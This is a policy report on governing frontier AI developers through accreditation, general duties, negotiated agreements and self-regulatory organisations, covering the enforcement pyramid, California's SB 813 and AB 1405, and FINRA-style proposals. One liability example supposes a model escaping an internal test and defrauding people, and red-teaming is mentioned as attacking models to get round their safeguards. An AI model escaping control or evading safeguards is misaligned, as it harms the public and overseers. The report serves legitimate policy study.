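# Accreditation, general duties and negotiated agreements as ways to govern frontier AI developers

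## What is co-regulation?

Under co-regulation, the state sets the aims for an industry and can enforce them, while firms or private bodies set or check much of the detail. It sits between self-regulation and mandatory rules. Under self-regulation, firms set and police their own standards and face no legal penalty for breaking them. Under mandatory rules, the state writes legal requirements that specify what every covered firm must do.

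*The spectrum of regulatory models and its application to the digital economy*, an OECD working paper by King, Cohen and colleagues (2026), finds that governments regulating digital businesses increasingly set the objectives themselves and let private actors choose the means, under public oversight. Arrangements of this kind are also among the options for governing frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability.

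### Four questions that separate the types

People in this field use labels loosely, so it helps to ask of any arrangement who writes the standard, who checks compliance, whom it binds, and what happens after a breach.

Under self-regulation, firms write and enforce the rules themselves, the rules bind only those who join, and the penalty for breaking them is damage to reputation or business relations. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models once they are in use, describes how this would work for companies that run models for customers. A voluntary body could hold its members to a standard through contracts and mutual pressure, but it would have no power over a provider that didn't join, or over someone who adapted a model whose internal parameters are freely available. The study rates self-regulation the weakest of its four scenarios, but finds that it has one advantage,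 in keeping a model's written reasoning open to monitoring.

Under a mandatory rule, a legislature or agency writes the requirement, officials check compliance, every firm within the rule's scope must obey, and a breach brings a legal penalty. Under co-regulation, private parties write the requirement, check compliance, or do both, but a breach still has legal consequences.

Some authors use "co-regulation" more narrowly. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, reserve it for self-regulation by an industry association that the government oversees or ratifies. One of their examples is a code for computerised supermarket checkouts in Australia, which the retailers' association negotiated with the competition regulator and consumer groups. A shopper who was charged the wrong price got the item free, so customers did much of the checking. The retailers had a reason to agree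 because one Australian parliament was considering a bill to require a price label on every item. The wider meaning used here also includes arrangements between the state and a single firm.

Five arrangements come up repeatedly in proposals for AI. In an accreditation scheme, a recognised body checks a developer against a standard and grants a status that it can withdraw. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is an industry body with binding rules and compulsory membership, supervised by a public agency. A general duty legally requires a firm to reach an outcome, such as taking reasonable care, but lets the firm choose the method. A negotiated agreement is a set of terms that a government and one or more firms settle between them, with or without legal force. Detailed rules are the usual form of mandatory rule.

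| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation scheme | The state, the checking body or a standards body, within aims that the state sets | A private body that the state recognises | Developers that seek the status, or all of them if the law makes it a condition of operating | Loss of the status and of any benefit attached to it |
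| SRO | The industry body, under a public agency's supervision | The industry body, with the agency watching over it | Every firm in the industry, since membership is compulsory | Discipline by the body, with the agency able to step in |
| General duty | The legislature states the outcome and the firm works out the method | A regulator or a court, often after something has gone wrong | Every firm within the law's scope | Damages, penalties or court orders |
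| Negotiated agreement | The government and the firms together | Whoever the terms name, which may be nobody | The firms that sign | A legal remedy if the terms have legal force, otherwise bad publicity or a threatened law |
| Detailed rule | The legislature or a regulator | Public inspectors, or auditors whom the law requires | Every firm within the rule's scope | Fines, prosecution or loss of a licence |

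The boundaries of co-regulation are unclear in practice. A general duty is as compulsory as a detailed rule, and it counts as co-regulation only because the firm supplies the detail. A negotiated agreement without legal force is hardly different from self-regulation unless it has a backstop, a harsher measure that follows if the agreement fails. A voluntary accreditation scheme can still give firms a strong reason to join if accreditation carries a safe harbour, which is legal protection that a firm earns by meeting a stated standard.

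Standards bodies use "accreditation" to mean the approval of organisations that check others. In this report, "accreditation" means the status that a developer receives, and "designation" means the state's recognition of a private body as fit to check developers, as with the independent verification organisations that California may designate.

Talking to the government does not by itself amount to any of the five. A 2026 American executive order lets certain frontier developers give officials limited access to a model shortly before its release, so that the officials can evaluate its security risks. BBB National Programs, in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), distinguishes such review from accountability, which it says usually also requires standards, independent evaluation and some way of judging a firm's conduct against its commitments. BBB National Programs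 runs self-regulation programmes for American industry, so it has an interest in the independent self-regulation it recommends. But the distinction is sound, because officials can learn a good deal about a model and still have no standard to hold its developer to.

### The enforcement pyramid

Regulators and scholars argued for decades over whether to persuade or punish a firm that falls short of the standard that applies to it. Ayres and Braithwaite, a legal scholar and a criminologist, held that an agency should be ready to do both but should try persuasion first. Their enforcement pyramid arranges an agency's possible responses from the mildest at the bottom to the harshest at the top. The width of each layer represents its share of enforcement activity, so the pyramid narrows because harsher responses are used less often.

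In their main example, which would suit workplace safety or nursing homes, an inspector starts by trying to persuade the firm to fix the problem. If that fails, the agency sends a warning letter. A firm that ignores the letter faces a civil fine, and then criminal prosecution. The agency can then temporarily close the plant or suspend the firm's licence, and finally it can revoke the licence. If the firm starts to comply at any point, the agency can return to gentler methods.

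Persuasion comes first partly because it takes fewer resources than punishment. A mining inspectorate that prosecutes at every opportunity spends time in court that it could spend inspecting mines. Heavy punishment also teaches firms to look for loopholes, which the state closes with ever more specific rules, and it offends managers who would have complied out of a sense of duty. Ayres and Braithwaite add that officials have to rely on persuasion where technology changes so fast that written rules go out of date, a point that applies easily to AI.

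The argument for having a top at all draws on game theory. The political scientist John Scholz modelled the agency and the firm as players who both do better by cooperating than by fighting, but who can each gain for a while by exploiting the other's good faith. When this game is repeated, a strategy called tit-for-tat often does best. The agency cooperates until the firm cheats, then retaliates, then forgives once the firm complies again. Without retaliation, a firm that cares only about money has an incentive to cheat.

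Firms with better motives also need the threat of the sanctions at the top of the pyramid. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who estimated from his experience of American price controls in the Second World War that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would probably obey, but only if the threat of punishing the 5 per cent was credible. These round numbers from one official are weak evidence, but it is plausible that most firms will not bear the cost of compliance while a rival gets away with ignoring the rules.

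According to the theory, some firms in an industry will exploit an agency that can only ask them to comply, but others may comply without a threat. In his fieldwork, Braithwaite found profit-making nursing homes that agreed to expensive improvements in places where the authorities never prosecuted.

The agency must also be able to carry out its threats. If its only power is to take a television station off the air, it will almost never do so, because the public would not accept that penalty for a minor offence, and the stations know this. Very harsh laws can therefore lead to weak regulation. Intermediate steps let the agency respond proportionately to each level of misconduct. They also discourage delay, because a firm that faces no escalation can put off compliance, bargain, and may win concessions.

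Ayres and Braithwaite therefore predict that the more severe an agency's ultimate sanction, the less often it should need to use it and the more of its work should consist of persuasion. Their evidence is only suggestive. In a survey of ninety-six Australian regulatory agencies, they found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, including the central bank and the regulators of drugs and offshore oil. But the book concedes that the data could not measure how well the agencies achieved their goals. An agency that never uses its most severe sanction may have compliant firms, or it may have become too lenient. Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, applied the same reasoning to tax authorities, with the added condition that the public see the authority as legitimate.

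A second pyramid covers a whole industry. The state starts with self-regulation and warns that it will impose something more intrusive if that fails. The next steps are enforced self-regulation, then direct regulation with discretionary punishment, and finally direct regulation with automatic punishment. The threat of escalation gives an industry association a reason to discipline its members, because one reckless firm can bring stricter regulation on all of them.

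### Rules that a firm writes and the state enforces

Enforced self-regulation predates the pyramid that later incorporated it. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed it as a remedy for criminal law's failure to control large companies. The state would compel each firm to write rules for its own circumstances. After hearing from citizens' groups, an agency would approve the rules or send them back as too lax. It could not approve rules below a minimum set by the legislature. The firm would then set up an independent compliance group to enforce its rules internally. Government inspectors would mainly check that this group was tough and independent, but they would still inspect firms too small to afford one.

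Two provisions distinguish the scheme from an ordinary company policy. Breaking the approved rules would be an offence, even though the firm had written them. And if managers overruled the compliance group, the group's director would have to report this to the agency or face criminal liability.

The case for the scheme is that firms can inspect themselves more thoroughly than governments can. At one Australian pharmaceutical plant that Braithwaite visited, the government sent one inspector for one day a year, with notice. The parent company sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. Company inspectors also knew the products better and could demand answers that staff would never volunteer to an official. This is only one plant, but the reason applies generally, because no government has the money to inspect every firm as closely as the firm can inspect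 itself. Braithwaite also warned that firms may be more capable of regulating themselves without being more willing to do so, and that under a purely voluntary programme they will tend to ignore any recommendation that costs them substantial money in the long run.

Tailored rules are supposed to avoid a dilemma with any common standard, which is either too vague to enforce well or too detailed to suit every firm. In corporate accounting, for example, a law that demands "true and fair" accounts is so vague that a defendant can always find an eminent accountant to defend what it did, while a fully detailed law cannot suit both a backyard business and a multinational bank. If each firm writes its own accounting rules and an agency approves them, the rules can be specific enough for a court to tell when the firm has broken them. Uneven standards may also protect the public better than uniform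 ones. As a common standard tightens, compliance costs more while the expected penalty stays roughly the same, so at some point more firms choose to accept the penalty and overall performance falls. With tailored rules, an agency could ask more of the firms that can comply cheaply.

Ayres and Braithwaite later suggested a softer variant in which the state writes default rules and any firm may propose its own instead. Most firms will do so if the defaults are unpleasant enough. They did not claim that enforced self-regulation was desirable in most circumstances, and they distinguished it from co-regulation because it deals with single firms. Under the wider definition, it is a demanding form of co-regulation. Frontier developers already write safety frameworks, which are their own published policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and these could be the basis for such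 rules. Under enforced self-regulation, an agency would have to approve each developer's framework, and departing from it would be illegal. The agency would also have to know enough to recognise a lax framework.

### Diffuse harm and information asymmetry

Information asymmetry is the gap between what a firm knows about its own risks and what a regulator or the public can find out. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a review of British policy, notes that an AI developer is better placed than its customers to assess what a model can do, because customers may have less expertise and less access to information on how the model works. Developers' own knowledge is also limited. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written partly by staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and escape detection. A regulator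 may therefore be unable to tell whether a firm is hiding a risk or does not know about it.

Diffuse harm is harm spread over so many people, or so hard to trace, that few victims can identify or sue whoever caused it. Carvão, Atir and Ancheva (2025), in *A Dynamic Governance Model for AI*, point to disinformation, which generative AI makes almost free to produce. If a flood of false material gradually reduces trust in elections, each citizen is harmed only slightly, and none can show which model or developer was responsible. Even establishing that the harm has occurred is hard. Carvão and colleagues judge that AI left the 2024 elections largely unaffected and that it is too early to know the longer-term effect on trust.

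In the economist Steven Shavell's model (*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, 1983), safety regulation falls short because the regulator does not know enough about the risk, and lawsuits fall short because an injurer may never be sued or may be unable to pay. Frontier AI presents both a regulator's lack of knowledge, which is a reason to leave decisions to firms, and untraceable harm, which is a reason not to.

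Supporters of voluntary and cooperative arrangements say that they encourage innovation, let oversight change as quickly as the technology, and draw on the people who understand it best. Critics doubt that firms will keep costly promises when victims cannot trace the harm to its source and outsiders cannot check the work. The two sides disagree about how much compliance a government can get without compelling firms, and how credible its threat to compel them has to be.

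## How does an accreditation scheme for AI developers work?

An accreditation scheme gives developers a reason to accept outside checks. Accreditation, which a developer gains by passing those checks, may win customers' trust, help the firm in court or, in the strictest schemes, be required to do business.

A public agency first designates checkers after reviewing their expertise, methods and independence from the industry. A developer then hires one of them to assess the firm or one of its models. If the result is good enough, the developer receives accredited status and the benefit that comes with it. The checker can later withdraw that status if the developer's safeguards weaken. The agency can also revoke the designation of a checker that has been careless or has grown too close to its clients.

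This arrangement partly addresses information asymmetry. An agency that cannot judge a frontier model may still be able to judge whether a checker is competent and honest. The agency must be able to do at least that, and the two main proposals for AI differ on how it would.

### Regulatory markets

The older proposal, which Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark first circulated in December 2019, would make participation mandatory for developers. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that governments should require AI companies to buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators. Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, a frontier developer that such a scheme would cover.

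They see two faults in the existing approaches. Legislatures and agencies can't turn their aims into technical requirements fast enough to keep up with AI. Industry standards bodies are better at the technical work, but many of the questions they would settle are about values, and the public has no control over these bodies. Engineers can be left to write the standard for steamboat boilers because everyone agrees that a boiler should not explode, but there is no such agreement about when a hiring system is unfair.

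In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcomes and private regulators work out how to achieve them. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. A private regulator gets a licence by showing that its methods achieve the required outcomes. It then sells its services to developers, who must choose a licensed regulator but can switch to another. Its authority to write requirements, monitor compliance and collect fines comes partly from its contract with the developer and partly from the state. Since every licensed regulator has to achieve the same outcomes, Hadfield and Clark expect regulators to compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency.

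One example concerns the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find ways around its safeguards. An expert group would issue the licences. At first it would apply the general principle that a company's testing should give high confidence that even the best available attacks could not make the model useful to terrorists who want to produce certain toxins. The group would decide what counted as high confidence and would add more specific requirements as it learned.

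This case is harder than self-driving cars because a government can compare regulators by counting crashes, but it can't count the biological attacks that good red-teaming prevented. The expert group would have to judge the quality of the testing directly, which would require much of the expertise that governments lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to recruit technical staff, but hope that private regulators would ease the shortage.

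Proponents want a market in regulatory services mainly to attract investment. Companies spend billions on making AI more capable and very little on tools for governing it. If the law guaranteed demand for regulatory services, investors would have a reason to fund such tools, and engineers to leave AI developers and build them. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries. Each country would keep its own requirements, but a developer could satisfy several governments by dealing with one regulator.

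### Protection from lawsuits in exchange for certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) borrowed much of this but made joining voluntary. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored California's bill on the subject. Under his plan, a government commission would license several private bodies, each of which would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer that opted in to one of them would undergo an annual audit. In return, it would get a safe harbour from tort claims (civil claims for injury or loss) when someone else's misuse of its model caused the harm.

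If a criminal used a certified developer's model to defraud thousands of people, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer. This protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it would not affect claims under consumer protection or civil rights statutes. The developer would also remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, so people could sue it if a model escaped from an internal test and defrauded them.

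Ball defends the safe harbour by comparing AI to the telephone network and the electricity supply. Someone who loses money to phone fraud can't sue the phone company, because nobody expects the provider of such a basic technology to pay for everything its customers do with it. He also worries that, without the safe harbour, judges and juries with no technical knowledge would set the first real standards for frontier AI, one unusual case at a time.

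One weakness of the comparison is that a phone company has little control over what its customers say, whereas a frontier developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and can often monitor how people use it. Ball also points out that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. In his scheme, the private standards would take the place of such regulation, so the case for the safe harbour depends on how demanding those standards turn out to be.

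Ball is willing to weaken the protection. It could apply only to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Or it could become a rebuttable presumption, meaning a court would assume the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side produced evidence that it hadn't. Ball concedes that some developers would probably stay out of the scheme under the weaker version.

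Developers' willingness to accept standards in return for a safe harbour also depends on how likely they are to be sued. The risk may be large for fraud or a cyberattack with identifiable victims, but it is small for diffuse harm. A developer would have little reason to accept expensive standards on disinformation in return for immunity from lawsuits that nobody could bring. Ball aims his scheme at physical injury and loss of property, and says that extending it to a problem such as algorithmic bias would require a matching protection under civil rights law.

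### What stops a checker from being lenient?

A checker that depends on developers for its income has a reason to please them, as also happens in financial and environmental audits. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay on these proposals, calls this their key design flaw. It recommends making developers buy liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money.

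Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch lenient regulators. It would measure each regulator's results and could suspend, revoke or attach conditions to its licence. They hope that private regulators would also expose rivals who cheat. But they warn that none of this works if the government is unwilling to regulate the regulators or fails to fund the work. They add that competition is hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a given kind of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them. Frontier AI is close to that situation, since a private regulator might have only five possible clients and would have a strong reason not to offend any of them.

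Under Ball's proposal, if the commission revoked a private body's licence for negligence, every developer that body had certified would lose its safe harbour, including those that had done nothing wrong. A developer that chose the most lenient body would therefore risk losing its safe harbour if another of that body's clients caused a disaster, which gives developers a reason to prefer a strict body.

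Ball calls revocation a deliberately blunt instrument, meant only for serious misconduct. But it may be too blunt to use at all, like the power to take a television station off the air in Ayres and Braithwaite's example. With so few frontier developers, one revocation might expose half the industry to lawsuits at once. The commission's threats would be more believable if it could also fine a checker or stop it from taking new clients.

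The two proposals also give developers different amounts of bargaining power. Under regulatory markets, a developer can change its regulator but can't leave the system. Under Ball's plan, it can leave whenever the standards burden it more than the safe harbour benefits it, so the private bodies have to keep their standards light enough for developers to stay. Ball regards this as a useful test of his system against ordinary tort law. It also means the public gets only as much safety as developers will accept in exchange for legal protection.

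### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

California's legislators considered an even more generous version of this exchange in SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025 with Fathom as its sponsor. Under the March 2025 version, the state's Attorney General would have designated one or more "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs) to certify AI models and applications.

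Each applicant would have submitted a plan for auditing developers and for dealing with specific dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and models that act autonomously. The plan would also have stated how long a certificate lasted and which updates to a model required a new one. The Attorney General would have had no power to modify these plans. A designation would have lasted three years, but the Attorney General could have revoked it earlier if, for example, a certified model caused significant harm.

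Certification would have given defendants an affirmative defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. They could have defeated a claim by showing that the model was certified when the injury happened, unless the claim was for intentional misconduct. This defence would have gone well beyond Ball's safe harbour, because it covered recklessness and harms that did not involve misuse by someone else. It would also have protected companies that used the model, not just its developer.

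The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis of the bill, used a self-driving car example to illustrate the problem. A company buys a certified driving system, notices serious safety problems with it and puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the developer.

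According to the analysis, immunity would also change how firms behave before an accident. A certified developer would have little financial reason to do more than the certificate required. A company that used a certified model would have a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about them might make its conduct look intentional. The certifying organisations would compete for business, which would tempt them to lower their standards, and the worst penalty they faced was losing their designation. The safeguards for their independence were also weak, because each applicant would have audited its own independence. Fathom told the committee that only a handful of bodies were likely to qualify and that it was one of them.

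A group of academics and civil society experts replied that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies, and that independent experts could set strong standards while remaining accountable to the government. This is a reasonable argument for using expert checkers, but not for giving certified firms immunity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee supported independent evaluation and suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough reward for certification. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, added that courts could already take account of a firm's compliance with good standards.

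The committee's objection is much stronger against the bill than against Ball's original plan. His safe harbour would have protected only the developer, so the pedestrian's family could still have sued the company that ran the cars. The objection still partly applies to his plan, because even a narrow safe harbour makes a developer less worried about misuse that it could have prevented.

McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. The presumption would have applied only to developers, and a claimant could have overcome it with evidence. The committee then approved the bill by 10 votes to 0, but the Senate Appropriations Committee held it back in May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). McNerney amended it again in January 2026, and the Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7.

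The Assembly then made more rounds of amendments. An Assembly committee analysis, apparently of a version from mid-2026, describes an "advanced safety standard" for AI systems that substantially exceeded the minimum legal requirements. The final text contains neither that standard nor the presumption of due care. The Assembly passed the bill on 30 August 2026 by 67 votes to 6, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September. The AI Frontiers essay describes SB 813 as having failed, but the bill became law without its liability shield.

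### What the two Californian laws require

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), the private bodies that California may designate as expert in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 more broadly covers anyone who carries out a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a firm needs to comply with state law. The table draws on the statutory texts in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

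| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it regulates | Bodies that want designation as IVOs | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered AI audit |
| Main date | The state must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028 | The registry must exist by 1 January 2029, when a ban on unregistered auditors begins |
| How a checker gets in | The state judges its expertise, methods, staff and independence | It pays a fee and files information about itself and its procedures |
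| Payment by the developer | Allowed at reasonable market rates, but never dependent on the result | Reasonable pay is not a conflict of interest by itself |
| Who receives reports | The state and the legislature get a yearly report on the IVO's methods, funding and governance | The audited firm gets the audit report |
| How a checker loses its standing | Suspension or termination, under procedures that the state has yet to write | Removal from the registry, and possible referral to the Attorney General |

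The state's Government Operations Agency will run both systems. Under SB 813, it must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Its procedures for suspending an IVO must take account of conflicts of interest, false statements, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses. The law sets no date for the first designation.

AB 1405 has the more detailed independence rules. An auditor can't take on a client if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, and it can't audit a system it helped to design or run. Nobody can work on an audit if they had a significant role at the client in the matter under audit during the previous 12 months. The people conducting an audit can't seek or accept a job with the client while the audit is under way. An earlier version extended this ban to 12 months after the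 audit, which would have done more to stop auditors from favouring a future employer.

Licensed accountants and accounting firms can satisfy these rules by following their own profession's standards. If one of them breaks the law, the state's accountancy board investigates. The agency may investigate other auditors after receiving a complaint, and it must give an auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the finding before removing it from the registry.

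An audit report must describe any deficiencies and say whether the developer has followed its own safety protocols, so far as these fall within the audit's scope. It must also disclose important gaps in the information or access that the auditor had. This disclosure matters because neither law gives auditors a right to see a developer's models or records. Neither law requires anyone to publish the report, so the public may learn very little about the developers, even if it learns a good deal about the auditors.

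Newsom has sought to speed up this timetable through Executive Order N-9-26. The statutes set only deadlines for the agency's preparations, so the agency can publish the criteria for IVOs before 2028 and open the registry before 2029. But an executive order cannot bring forward the ban on unregistered auditors, because AB 1405 fixes the ban's start date.

California has enacted only the first half of an accreditation scheme. The state will designate checkers, but neither law creates a certificate or any other status for a developer. SB 813 also requires the agency to announce that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

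### Does an audit bring any legal benefit?

Summaries of the two laws can mislead on this point, partly because many descriptions of SB 813 were written when it still had a liability shield. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that companies opt in to independent verification to earn "a trusted signal" and "legal clarity". This describes Fathom's general model but fits the signed law poorly.

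The final text of SB 813, as GovBuddy reproduces it, covers lawsuits claiming that an AI system caused harm. In these cases, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A court can consider the audit, but it does not have to presume that the developer took care, and the developer has no immunity. The law also does not make a firm liable merely for failing to meet one of these standards. AB 1405 does not address the liability of audited firms.

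An audit can help a developer in court, but only as one piece of evidence. A good audit would probably have counted for something in a negligence case even without the provision, because these cases usually depend on whether the firm took reasonable care. The provision may make it easier to get a court to consider the audit. But it does not require the audit to count in the developer's favour, so an audit could also hurt the developer. A claimant could point to an audit that found a serious weakness and ask why the developer released the model anyway.

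Neither law requires developers to have an audit. This is explicit in SB 813. AB 1405 regulates only auditors, so it will matter to developers mainly if another law requires audits, as one in Illinois does, or if they choose to have one.

SB 813 defines an IVO by its expertise in assessing the risks of AI, and an IVO does not have to audit legal compliance in order to register. CIO Dive, a trade publication, was therefore only partly right to report that the bill sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. Assessing risk is quite different from auditing compliance, because a developer could have excellent internal controls and still have a model with dangerous abilities that nobody has found. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a Fathom author, compares independent verification to a crash test of the product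 rather than an audit of whether a developer kept its word. Covered audits under AB 1405 are closer to that kind of audit.

Connecticut offers developers more. According to the AI Frontiers essay, its 2026 AI law sets up a pilot with up to five IVOs, whose certification would help a company in court without shielding it entirely. The pilot may be the first real test of whether a modest legal benefit is enough to attract developers.

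### Too many schemes and too few standards

Industry groups opposed SB 813 too, even when it contained the liability shield. TechNet, an association of technology companies, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the state should build on established standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, instead of creating its own. If every state designates its own checkers under its own criteria, a developer might have to pass many versions of the same test.

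The signed law partly answers this complaint. The agency must align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable and try to accept reports that a firm has already commissioned for similar purposes. Ball also replies that private bodies, unlike state agencies, can work across state lines. But using the same private body would not remove the differences between states' liability rules, so he would prefer a single federal scheme.

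The California Chamber of Commerce objected that AB 1405 was premature. According to Citizen Portal, its representative told legislators that there were no objective standards for judging the quality of AI auditors, and that a registry without such standards would produce inconsistent audits and create distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements.

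The Chamber has the stronger argument. Financial auditors work with accounting rules that took decades to develop, and nothing comparable exists for frontier AI. AB 1405 allows for such a gap by requiring auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The delay until 2029 gives standards bodies some time to develop them. Until they do, registration will show that an auditor has filed paperwork and accepted some rules on independence, but not that it can tell whether a frontier model is safe.

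### Will careless developers volunteer?

Developers that expect to pass are the most likely to join a voluntary scheme. A developer with poor safeguards would have to pay for the assessment and for improvements, and would risk a bad result that could later be used as evidence in court. It would probably not join, although it most needs checking.

Supporters reply that a developer outside the scheme is still subject to tort law, so under Ball's plan it would face misuse claims without the protection that accredited developers get. They add that if most of its rivals were accredited, customers might start to ask why it was not, and large companies and government departments could insist on accreditation before buying.

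Both replies depend on the benefit being large. California's law offers almost no legal advantage, and pressure from customers will be weak where the harm falls on people who never bought the product. A bank may want proof that a model keeps its data safe, but it has less reason to pay extra for a model that is harder to use as a weapon against strangers. A more generous safe harbour would attract more developers, but it would also create the problems that the California Senate Judiciary Committee described.

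The other solution is to make the checks compulsory. A coalition of advocacy groups that opposed the liability shield told the committee that the best option was to require regulation, as the law does for other products that can cause substantial harm. In July 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to the AI Frontiers essay, the bill would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal overseers. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the bill by comparing AI companies with Boeing and drug makers, which can't decide for themselves whether their products are ready. Those companies can't sell a new airliner or medicine without a review, so the comparison supports compulsory checks much better than it supports a voluntary scheme.

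## Could AI companies police one another under a public supervisor?

A careless developer could decline voluntary accreditation but would have to join a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). Most proposals for an AI SRO copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American securities brokers.

### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private, non-profit body funded by its members' fees. According to FINRA's *2025 Industry Snapshot*, its board includes both people from the industry and governors who represent the public, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, oversees it. Firms must register with FINRA to do securities business with the public. In 2025, FINRA had 3,184 member firms and 639,723 registered representatives, the people at those firms who deal with securities.

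FINRA drafts its own rules, but the SEC has the final say. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it, according to *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). A full rewrite first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA also examines its members and investigates suspected breaches. A firm it punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's budget is $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's.

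FINRA brought 730 disciplinary actions in 2024, expelling 4 firms and barring 182 people, according to its *Key Statistics*. It also ordered $75.6 million in fines and surrendered profits, and another $24 million in restitution. Fines alone came to $74.2 million in 2025, according to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. But formal cases fell by about 23 per cent that year, according to a law firm's count in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire*. Brian Rubin, a securities lawyer, suggests in PLANADVISER that FINRA now prefers to have firms fix their less serious problems, which is roughly what Ayres and Braithwaite would advise.

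Congress originally let stock exchanges largely govern themselves under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, as a Cato Institute (2026) commentary recounts. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, said that the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door", loaded but preferably never used. Self-regulation fell short of what Congress wanted, so in 1975 Congress gave the SEC power to review more of the industry's rules and disciplinary decisions, and to write rules of its own. A country that copied only the 1934 arrangement for AI would leave out the powers that Congress had to add later.

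### Giving legal powers to the Frontier Model Forum

AI developers already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates its members' work on managing risk. When Thomas wrote in April 2026, every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to it. But the Forum has no legal authority, so it cannot legally require a member to delay a dangerous model. Membership is voluntary, so a member that dislikes the Forum's advice can leave. No agency supervises the Forum.

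Thomas, a Harvard law student, proposes that Congress create a new agency to supervise the Forum and require every developer above a certain size to join. Size could be measured by computing power, revenue or research spending. Each developer would have a seat on the Forum's board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. The Forum would write rules on catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, and leave matters like copyright and job losses to others. It might set a minimum testing period before release or require developers to spend a minimum share of revenue on safety.

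He gives the example of a model that scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. Its developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results were poor, the developer would have to improve the safeguards or withhold the model. If it released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the developer. The agency could go to court itself if the Forum did nothing.

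The electricity grid provides a precedent for promoting an existing industry body in this way. Writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in 2024, Christopher Covino describes how Congress authorised the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to oversee rules on the grid's reliability after blackouts swept the northeastern United States in 2003. Congress left the writing and enforcement of those rules to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry association that was already decades old. The Commission approves NERC's standards and can ask for new ones, and grid operators must follow them.

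NERC is a closer model for AI than FINRA in one way, because its main purpose is to prevent failures that could spread far beyond the company that caused them. Covino suggests the Forum and developers' existing safety commitments could grow into something similar. He also points out that the grid's self-regulation evolved over decades, while AI developers release new models every few months.

### The Trump administration's plan

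The FINRA model gained powerful supporters in the summer of 2026. Google adopted it in a policy framework in June, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). On 14 July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, called for an American standards body under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough.

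Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. According to the version in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it, but President Trump had not yet seen it. The new regulator would report to the SEC, and both AI companies and Wall Street firms would help set its standards.

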